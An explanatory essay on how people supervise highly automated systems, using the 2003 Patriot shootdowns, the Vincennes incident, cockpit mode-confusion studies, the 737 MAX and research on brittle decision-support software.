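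Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that a person needs about 5,000 hours of coached practice, or two years of full-time work, to reach the lowest level of expertise in a demanding job. US crews qualified in well under half that time. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either of the longer programmes is the right length, and they give no figures on whether Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

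Many of these crews had never acquired the skills, so "skill decay" is the wrong description. Bainbridge had noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators who still had their old skills, and warned that later generations would lack them. Automation can also get in the way of learning. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that software that filters information for an operator may remove the details from which a beginner would learn to recognise a situation. They leave open whether Patriot operators should start on less automated equipment.

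Reform after 2003 was uneven. The laboratory and the air-defence school successfully tried out training in which experts coached operators through exercises designed to build specific skills. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the coaching, which he considered more important. The Army also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they had time to become good at the job.

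### A crew that cannot disagree

After more than 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that if a crew lacks adequate training, the automated weapon it operates is "a de facto fully automated system". In 2011 he wrote, a little more cautiously, that poor training combined with extensive automation "can result in" such a system.

He means that the power to stop or refuse an engagement makes a difference only if the crew can tell when to use it. A crew that can't judge the machine's labels and accepts all of them gets as many tracks wrong as the machine would alone, though it may slow things down and will probably take the blame. This is true whether the machine waits for the crew's approval or only gives it a chance to object. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified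 track.

The remark goes too far if taken literally. Even a badly trained crew can refuse to fire, and commanders can restrict what the system does. After the war the Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. This gives the crew time to think and prevents automatic launches it didn't expect. But the crew still needs some basis for judging whether to consent, and Weapon Safe can't provide that.

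US air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and that officials have treated the requirement as met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. In their 2006 report, he and his colleagues proposed a definition that requires decisions to fire, or not to fire, to come from conscious reasoning about the situation. Checking which mode the system was in would not be enough to confirm that a decision met this definition.

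### The Navy's approach with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Both track objects in the air by radar, and both can identify a track automatically, recommend a target for the crew to engage, or engage it without any action by the crew. A person can halt an automatic engagement in either system. Despite these similarities, the Army and Navy used the systems very differently.

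The Army's guidance, training and experience in 1991 encouraged crews to rely on the machine. The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not work properly, and tells sailors that their training never ends.

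Kahn and colleagues use this contrast to show that an organisation can make its members more or less inclined to trust a machine. The contrast is good evidence that Patriot's technology didn't force the Army to use it as it did. But the systems also differed. Aegis crews could separately automate queries to aircraft, identification and the removal of false tracks, and could limit the automatic queries to a chosen area. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it gave operators very few such choices. Some of the difference between the services may therefore have come from the equipment.

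A human-centred approach did not prevent disaster either. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew had received intelligence warning of an attack. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Unlike the crews in Iraq, who accepted wrong information from the machine, the Vincennes crew failed to take in correct information.

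The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote came out three years after this incident, so it can't show how sceptical the Vincennes crew had learned to be. Its advice also shows that scepticism about equipment doesn't necessarily make people slower to fire. Under the manual, sailors must assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it hasn't given the correct reply.

These cases can't show which service had the safer approach, because there are too few of them and the systems faced different threats. They suggest that telling a crew to trust itself more or the machine less helps little unless the crew can also work out which of them is right.

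### Whether automation saves people

Armed forces often hope that automation will let them do the same job with fewer people. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) list this among the mistaken beliefs that affect what armed forces buy, along with the beliefs that automation reduces errors and the need for training. Like critics of the substitution myth, they argue that automation creates new work, which requires highly proficient operators.

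Patriot offers some support for this. Each engagement station had a crew of three, but one handled communications, so two people fought the air battle. After 2003 the Army sought to remedy the highly automated system's mistakes partly by adding people, and tested an additional command cell at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship. Hawley reports that the air-defence branch had come to accept that two people in a van could no longer do the job.

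Automation can still save labour. Patriot's task had also become harder since 1984, with ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones added to the aircraft it was built to fight. Without automation, the task might have needed even more people or been impossible. A fair comparison would count everyone the system depends on, including instructors, maintainers and headquarters staff, at the same level of performance, because a smaller crew at the console may only mean that the work has moved elsewhere.

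### When people are too slow

Hawley thinks highly automated weapons are clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles at once that the defenders can't deal with them individually. If 12 missiles had to be engaged within one minute and an operator needed ten seconds to consider each, the operator would get through only six. During such an attack, an operator who distrusts the automation and insists on checking everything could cause as much harm as one who trusts it blindly.

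Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she wrote, designers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Some engineers would go further and respond to the ironies she describes by improving the machines. Hawley and colleagues trace this view to Alphonse Chapanis, an American pioneer of human factors, whose approach in 1970 was to let the machine do whatever it could. Supporters argue that making a machine more reliable costs less than making a person more reliable, and that many systems perform better overall when machines do most of the work. Hawley and colleagues object that this leaves people with an arbitrary set of tasks, which may demand too much or too little of them and may not fit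 together in a way they can understand.

The engineers still have a good point. If a crew catches none of the machine's errors, halving the error rate halves the number of mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that automation has made flying much safer, even though it may have eroded pilots' skills. Bainbridge's argument does not rule out a machine so reliable that a human monitor would add very little.

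Hawley uses the design writer Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for the stage between manual control and fully reliable automation. At this stage, the machine works well enough for people to lose touch with the task, but people are still needed when it fails. Patriot's developers tried to get past this stage by improving the technology, including its methods of recognising targets, but crew and machine together remained unreliable at identifying tracks.

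Much depends on whether testers can measure how often a weapon will go wrong in war, where unusual situations are common and the enemy tries to deceive it. Testers can be more confident about a narrow task in empty airspace than about telling friend from foe in a crowded sky. Even in ballistic-missile defence, friend can be mistaken for foe, as when the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false missile track.

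### Hawley's conditions for prudent use

Hawley sets three conditions for using such systems prudently. The first is that users accept that the system can be wrong. Crews should build trust gradually, as they learn where the system does well and where it needs closer checking, and shouldn't assume that good performance in one situation will carry over to another. This is hard because serious errors are rare, and a crew may serve for years without seeing one. Trainers would have to show crews realistic failures, and the Army did start to include incidents like those of 2003 in its training.

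The second condition is a high level of expertise. Crews need hands-on practice with difficult cases to build their skills and understanding of the system, and success in fixed drills shouldn't be enough to qualify them. Hawley observes that rote training makes operators brittle in the same way as the software, so both are likely to fail in the same unfamiliar situation. To meet this condition, the Army would have to lengthen training and keep people in their posts longer, which would put some strain on the rest of the force.

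The third condition concerns how the armed forces develop weapons. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves through development, testing and fielding in order. Most of the serious evaluation comes near the end, when there is seldom enough time or money to change the basic design. Hawley wants developers to revise both requirements and design as they learn how people work with the system. Experienced operators would try out prototypes early and under realistic time pressure, because there are few firm rules for combining people with automation and many problems appear only in use. He considers changing the procurement process even more daunting than solving the technical problems.

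## Commands that mean different things in different modes

Caps lock is a familiar example of a mode. When it is on, letter keys produce capitals instead of small letters, so someone who doesn't notice it can press the right keys and still enter the wrong password. This is mode confusion, which means acting as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another.

In a cockpit or a missile battery, mode confusion can lead to an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Longer training, like the training Hawley wanted for Patriot crews, should make these surprises rarer, but they also happen to experienced professionals.

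### How automation surprises arise

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, attribute many of the surprises airline pilots encounter to the growing number of modes. Early automated systems had few modes, and a mode changed only when the operator changed it. Newer airliners had a flight management system, a set of computers that could fly a planned route from take-off to landing. The system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It also changed modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or when a pilot's instruction would have made the flight unsafe. In an earlier study, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, pilots told Sarter and Woods that these changes surprised them.

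A person using a simple device makes a mode error only by doing something in the wrong mode, but the supervisor of a system that changes modes by itself can also make one by doing nothing.

Modes also combine. A machine with six two-position settings has 64 possible combinations, and one command may have different effects in several of them. The cockpit displays showed different settings in different places, so pilots had to work out the combined effect themselves and had little help predicting what the aircraft would do next. Some displays were ambiguous even about a single setting. In one airliner, pilots used the same window to enter a rate or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same there as 2.5 degrees.

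Sarter and Woods describe how a hidden change of mode contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines went to idle and the automation maintained speed by lowering the nose, ignoring any altitude limits the crew had programmed. A pilot could enter this mode by selecting a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, selecting a lower one activated the mode without the knob being pulled. The pilot apparently didn't realise that the aircraft was that close, so he had no reason to expect or check for a new mode. The crew discovered the mode change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

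### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then tested how well twenty volunteer airline pilots understood these modes. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for that aircraft. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor acting as the second pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems that pilots had reported or that they themselves had seen in training, and they asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

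Just before take-off, the pilots had to describe how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttle levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

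| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Include disconnecting the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both main mode indications during the take-off run | 5 |
| Recall the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

On the last task, seven of the 20 pilots knew no way to leave the mode. If a controller told a crew on final approach to turn at once to avoid another aircraft, the pilots would have no time to try buttons that didn't work.

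The researchers also simulated the loss of the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at that display. The researchers did not time this precisely.

Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to activate a mode to reach it at least once, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so. Sarter and Woods contrast the automation with a human colleague, who would understand a new altitude as an instruction to go there. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, none of which is in the table. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. In routine flying, pilots could rely on the few modes they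 understood well, so they seldom discovered what they had misunderstood about the others.

Because the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, the figures don't measure how often pilots make these errors on ordinary flights. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off rather than performing it, and feeling the lever move forward under the hand might have alerted some of them. Still, fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing a route or entering a holding pattern. An examiner who tested only the routine tasks would have concluded that most of these pilots had mastered the system.

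### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The second of Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 followed a precaution against another accident like the first. After a battery destroyed a British Tornado, commanders apparently wanted each target checked again before the system fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode, which was needed to defend against ballistic missiles, but had the launchers put on standby. A battery could then track a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

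Hawley describes an incident under this arrangement in which electromagnetic interference affecting the radar produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the launchers prepared to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode and only standby was holding them back, so the first launcher to become available fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the target as it drew near and, since there was no ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

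The effect of the order depended on two settings:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | No launch until an operator authorises it (**the result the director expected**) |
| Automatic mode | No launch (**the situation before the order**) | Launch unless an operator halts it (**the actual result**) |

The director's order makes sense if he thought he was moving the batteries into the top right cell. Hawley leaves open whether he didn't know they were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what readiness would do in that mode. If he didn't know the mode, he needed better information about the batteries. If he forgot its effect, he needed a reminder when he gave the order, or a procedure that made preparing to fire and firing separate steps.

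The two settings also involved people in different places, with the director at headquarters and the launchers in the batteries below him. Sarter and Woods observe that a system's modes become harder to track when several people can operate it. Using standby as a safeguard probably made matters worse, because it gave a second meaning to an ordinary order to prepare. When only a launcher's status prevented a launch, anyone who changed that status was also deciding whether to fire.

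An Army board of inquiry later recommended a formal reprimand for the director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch but did not. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, and blamed the crews' training and the command climate instead. He also doubted that the launch crew knew it had engaged an F/A-18.

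The board's reports are secret, so the only source here for its case against the director is Hawley, who disagreed with it. The board and Hawley may disagree less than it seems, because the evidence could have been on the screens, as the board believed, without the director taking it in during the missile's short flight. The pilots overlooked the missing glideslope symbols even though they had far more time and were in no danger.

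Hawley's descriptions of the event also differ slightly. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that the system had fired at a false track, with no real object behind it, and that the interceptor had then found the aircraft by chance. The later version is more detailed, and the earlier one may be a summary. The difference affects what engineers would need to fix, because a system that classified real aircraft perfectly could still fire at a false track.

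After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made an accidental launch much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot fired no more missiles in that phase of the war, and no more ballistic missiles came.

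### Track 4474

A similar confusion may have led the USS Vincennes crew to report mistakenly that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending, shortly before the ship shot it down in 1988. One explanation is that the crew was reading correct information about a different aircraft.

Ships' combat systems give each aircraft they follow a track number. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the US Navy's director of history, the captain of the Vincennes asked about the approaching airliner, calling it track 4474. By then the Aegis computer had matched the airliner with a track from the frigate USS Sides and was following it under the frigate's number, 4131. The computer had given 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. The captain heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

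The error Cox describes works like a mode error, although a track number isn't a mode in the usual sense. The computer had changed what the number referred to, so a familiar question produced an answer about something else.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) did not explain the altitude error. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the error the most puzzling mistake of all and wrote that the investigation could not reconcile the crew's belief with the later analysis of the data. His discussion of the error does not mention track numbers.

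Cox's explanation is plausible but may not account for everything. The sailor who reported the descent testified that he repeated it as the aircraft came closer, and three others in the control room supported him. If they all kept reading the data for 4474, the change of number could explain all their reports. They may also have influenced one another, and Crowe was unsure whether they had reached the conclusion independently. Cox lists the inquiry and a 2012 history by David Crist among his sources, so he is interpreting earlier evidence.

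How much the error mattered is also uncertain. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from an airfield shared with the military, was heading for a ship in the middle of a gunfight and did not answer warnings. But Crowe was not a detached judge, since he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

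A second error on the Vincennes resembles mode confusion more closely. A sailor used IFF (identification friend or foe), the equipment that sends aircraft a coded radio query, and received a reply on a military code. He thought it came from the airliner and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. But he had aimed the query at the area around the airport, and selecting the airliner on his screen did not move the query area, which he had to do by hand. Crowe thought the reply might have come from another aircraft, and Cox thinks it most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. Like the pilots who entered a new altitude without activating a mode, the sailor had entered his new target in one part of the system while another part kept using the old one.

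### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

In 2024 Dekker and Woods made failures like these part of a more general argument, which begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts on a model of the world and can't detect whether the model matches the actual world. When the two differ, the machine does what would have been right if the model were accurate. Patriot behaved this way in 2003, since firing was a reasonable response to the ballistic missile in its data.

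Someone then has to notice the mistake and intervene. Dekker and Woods argue that this is hardest when the automation has three features:

- It is strong, meaning that people have given it the authority to act by itself.
- It is silent, meaning that it gives people little indication of what it is doing or will do next.
- It is difficult to direct, meaning that people can't easily change what it does without switching it off.

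Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, stopped after ten seconds and started again five seconds later. The first crew did not know that MCAS existed. Before the second crash, Boeing issued a procedure for cutting off the electric motor that MCAS used and turning a wheel by hand. But the aircraft was diving so fast that the crew couldn't turn the wheel against the force of the air, and restoring power to the motor also restored MCAS.

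Dekker and Woods argue that the automation failed even though MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do, because the software cannot be judged apart from its sensor, its warnings and the pilots who had to supervise it. They want developers to treat strong, silent misbehaviour as one of the main ways any such system can fail, and to include it in risk analysis and testing from the start. In his seminar slides *When AI Agents Misbehave*, Woods (2025) extends the warning to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input.

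Comparing two sensors probably would have prevented both MCAS crashes, so an engineer might argue that MCAS needed a second sensor and not a general theory. Dekker and Woods expect this objection and answer that fixing each cause separately leaves the next system exposed to a different cause. That is a good reason to look for the pattern in new designs, but a collection of accidents can't show how often strong automation causes harm compared with how often it prevents it. A system that keeps aircraft within safe limits presumably does both.

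The three features also do not fit every case. Patriot's automatic mode was strong, and Hawley's complaint that operators had few points at which to influence it suggests that it was difficult to direct. On the Vincennes, the captain made the decision to fire, so any fault in Aegis lay in how it presented information, not in how much authority it had.

### Why the loop categories miss these failures

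The battery that shot down the F/A-18 is hard to place in a loop category. Automatic mode normally puts a human on the loop, meaning that the battery fires unless somebody stops it. With the launchers on standby, however, the battery could not fire until a person acted, which is closer to having a human in the loop. The director's order removed that condition and put the human back on the loop, although nobody had touched the switch between semi-automatic and automatic mode.

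The battery met the requirement of whichever label applied, since a person had to act before the launch and did, and people could also abort the missile in flight. But the director didn't mean to fire, so his action was not an approval. "In the loop" describes a rule requiring someone's approval, and an observer who checks only that a person took the required step can mistake a slip for consent.

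The "on the loop" category has a related weakness, because a supervisor can stop an attack only if he knows that one is under way. A director who believes he has only prepared his launchers has no reason to look for a missile to abort. The board judged the director by his failure to stop a launch that, according to Hawley, he had not meant to order.

The categories still make a difference. In semi-automatic mode, the launchers would not have fired on the same order until an operator authorised the shot, and the F/A-18 would probably have survived. In 2004 the Defense Science Board recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. As Hawley quotes it, the recommendation also included operator awareness of the engagement process and training on confusing situations with surprises that operators had not been briefed on. Those additions matter because the Vincennes already had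 a human in the loop. Its captain deliberately gave the order to fire but was wrong about which aircraft he was firing at.

### Whether better displays would be enough

A sceptic could accept this analysis and still, with good reason, regard these as ordinary interface faults that designers should correct with better displays. Crowe recommended studying a way to show on the ship's large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and doing further work to make Aegis's displays suit rapid decisions. Sarter and Woods proposed fewer and simpler modes, displays that trace what the automation has done and predict what it will do, and signals of mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy. If the director's console had warned him that readying the launchers would fire a missile, he might not have given the order.

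But people can miss or fail to use information that they have. Pilots didn't notice that the glideslope symbols were missing, although the absence was in plain view. Three pilots in the same study had the knowledge to realise that they should disconnect the autothrottle, but did so only when the researchers asked about it directly. A display that predicts the machine's behaviour is also hard to build, since that behaviour depends on events that haven't happened yet.

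Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that the usual usability rules focus on a user's actions and the machine's responses, and help less with noticing events, making sense of them and coordinating a response. They propose 14 more rules, based on a review of 120 articles and revised after 21 practitioners in two groups tried them. The practitioners commented on the rules and used them to rate existing designs. This is a sensible way to make the rules clearer, but it doesn't show whether operators make fewer mistakes with systems that follow them.

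A clear display of modes would not have corrected the false track either. The director would have known that his order meant firing, but his screen would still have shown an incoming ballistic missile, and with seconds to decide, he might have fired deliberately.

A weapon's loop category does not show whether it has a better display, even where one would solve the problem. Two batteries in automatic mode belong in the same category even if only one has a display warning its crew that "ready" means "fire". A defender of the categories could say that they are meant only to settle who has the authority to attack, and that testers should examine the displays separately. That is reasonable as long as officials don't take the category as proof that a person will knowingly make the decision.

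## What happens at the edge of a machine's competence

Better mode displays do not help when the machine's model of the situation is wrong, as Patriot's was in 2003 when interference produced a false missile track. Every machine has a competence envelope, the range of situations it can handle as designed. Brittleness is a sudden loss of performance when a situation falls outside that envelope.

Hawley calls Patriot's engagement software brittle because it coped badly with ambiguous cases and left them to the operators.

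### Why the edge is hard to see

Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, lists several ways in which decision-support software becomes brittle. Its designers may fail to foresee a situation. They may knowingly give it a simplified model of the task, either to save time or money or because the technology allows nothing better. They may also misjudge how the software will behave, or make a mistake in building it. Designers who simplify on purpose know roughly where the model will fail, though they may not tell the users.

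A machine operating within its limits may give no sign of how close it is to them. Suppose ice is building up on one wing of an aircraft, and the autopilot has to add one degree of correction each minute to keep the wings level. It can apply ten degrees at most. For ten minutes the aircraft flies straight and the pilot notices nothing. In the eleventh minute the autopilot needs more correction than it can apply and disconnects, and the pilot takes over an iced-up aircraft that is already rolling. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the controls getting heavier from the start.

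People can also hide the edge of a machine's competence. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes the boundary of a system's abilities as a zone that may be sharp or blurred and may move. Woods thinks the people in charge generally underestimate how brittle their systems are, because others in the organisation see trouble coming and work around it. If an operator has learned to ignore the labels that the software always gets wrong over one stretch of coast, the battery's record stays clean and headquarters thinks the machine is reliable, but a replacement operator may not know to ignore those labels.

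The usual safeguard against brittleness is to keep a person in the loop to make the final decision. Smith calls this the typical "safety valve". It depends on the person recognising a bad suggestion after the machine has made it.

### Thirty pilots and a flawed route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this safeguard on 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each pilot had to decide what an aircraft already in the air should do about bad weather ahead. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

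- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Constraints:** The pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic:** The pilot had both of these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, assuming that he wanted no turbulence and no rain.

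All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The researchers knew that the program treated weather forecasts as certain, and they chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose this weakness. When the limits were no turbulence and no rain, the program proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown together. Layton and colleagues considered a western route better.

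The table shows how many of the ten pilots with each version chose the computer's route. For the second and fourth cases, it counts any route on the same side of the storm as the computer's.

| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Good, with helpful winds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
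| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Shortest, but on the side towards which the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues stress that a design could lead 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. But one of the ten pilots who only sketched chose the same eastern route without any suggestion, so the computer accounts for perhaps three of the four poor choices. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between four pilots in ten and one in ten. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

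The first case provides firmer evidence that the design affected the pilots' choices. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the two more automated versions took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched, a statistically significant difference. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm. To draw the route one leg at a time, they had to enlarge the map near a point where the aircraft could turn towards its destination. There they saw how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed clear of the weather. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but in the third case the pilots needed to doubt the forecast.

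Most pilots with the automatic version explored alternatives instead of blindly accepting the poor route. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather in the third case, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots who could set constraints. Several pilots with the automatic version rejected the western route only because it had moderate turbulence in its last third, then went back to the computer's suggestion by default. One of them later told the researchers that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation to help a designer.

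The suggestions could also be useful. In the second case, four of the sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of those pilots had not looked at the wind display and did not realise they would face strong headwinds. In the third case, one sketcher planned a detour around the whole storm that would have used 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved. They suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm and make the pilot choose, but they warn that pilots might then overlook a better route the computer had missed.

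Smith reports results from 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. He concludes that a suggestion made early in a person's evaluation can change both how they understand the situation and which option they choose. This makes human review a weaker safeguard, because the person who should catch a poor suggestion may see it while still forming a view of the problem.

### How Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile

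Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF inquiry.

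The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. This type of missile homes in on radar signals, so they had reason to think their battery was the target. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, but the official summary does not include this figure.

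Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A battery that recognises only a few types of missile may not defend itself against an unfamiliar one, which is a reason to use broad criteria, although they cause more false alarms. Even with its broad criteria, Patriot would not have classified a friendly aircraft as a missile if the aircraft had answered IFF queries with an encrypted reply.

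ZG710's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working. On the way back, the Tornado crew noted that the switches were set correctly. The RAF had procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. The fault put the aircraft outside the conditions in which Patriot could tell it from a missile, and neither crew had any way of knowing this.

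All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted IFF code, known as Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, which the inquiry counted as a contributory factor. Loading the codes might not have saved ZG710, because a power failure could have disabled both modes. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a nearby battery that had proper voice and data links. The crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The poor connection may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

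Waiting might have prevented the shootdown too. The Tornado's flight path was about to change, and the system would then probably have reclassified the aircraft. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly and engage early, and their training focused on generic threats instead of false alarms or the weapons Iraq had.

Whether this counts as brittleness is debatable. The Tornado met all the criteria and the software applied them as programmed, so the only fault was arguably a bad setting. Tighter criteria might well have saved the aircraft. However, the inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. A different fault could have produced another false alarm, and the crew would have been just as isolated and unprepared to question it.

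The head of RAF Strike Command made two further recommendations that would help people notice such a fault. Every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and engineers should modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning.

### Saturation and graceful extensibility

Woods's theory is about graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch its capacity when events go beyond its envelope. He defines it as the opposite of brittleness. For example, an emergency department cannot treat all the victims of a major accident in its usual way, but it may still cope if it can call in more staff, find more space and change which patients it treats first.

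The theory assumes that resources are finite and that conditions keep changing. Any unit, from one operator to a whole battalion, therefore has a limited range of responses, and some events will exceed that range. Woods calls the unused part of this range the unit's capacity for manoeuvre. Saturation occurs when current demands have used it all up. The risk of saturation depends on how the remaining capacity compares with present and future demands. Woods wants organisations to measure this risk, because a unit can perform well with almost no capacity left.

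A simple count of tracks shows how quickly a crew can fall behind. Suppose that a crew needs ten seconds to check a track, so it can check six per minute. Normally four new tracks arrive each minute and the crew has capacity to spare. Then the number rises to nine per minute. If *a* tracks arrive and the crew can check *c* of them each minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is

(*a* − *c*) × *t* = (9 − 6) × *t* = 3*t*.

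After two minutes, six tracks are waiting, and a new one waits a full minute before the crew looks at it. If the crew has only a minute to decide about each track, as the crew that fired at the Tornado did, it now reaches every new track too late, even though it is still checking six tracks per minute, more than on a normal day. After five minutes the backlog is 15. If arrivals then fall to four per minute, the backlog shrinks by only two per minute, and the crew needs another seven and a half minutes to clear it.

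A neighbouring battery could take over three tracks per minute, which would stop the backlog from growing. How much this helps depends on when it starts:

| Minutes since the surge began | Backlog without help | Backlog with help from minute 1 | Backlog with help from minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 24 | 3 | 15 |

A new track waits half a minute if help comes early and two and a half minutes if it comes late, even though the neighbour does the same amount of work in both cases. The longer wait lasts as long as the surge continues, so it is important to ask for help before the crew is obviously in trouble.

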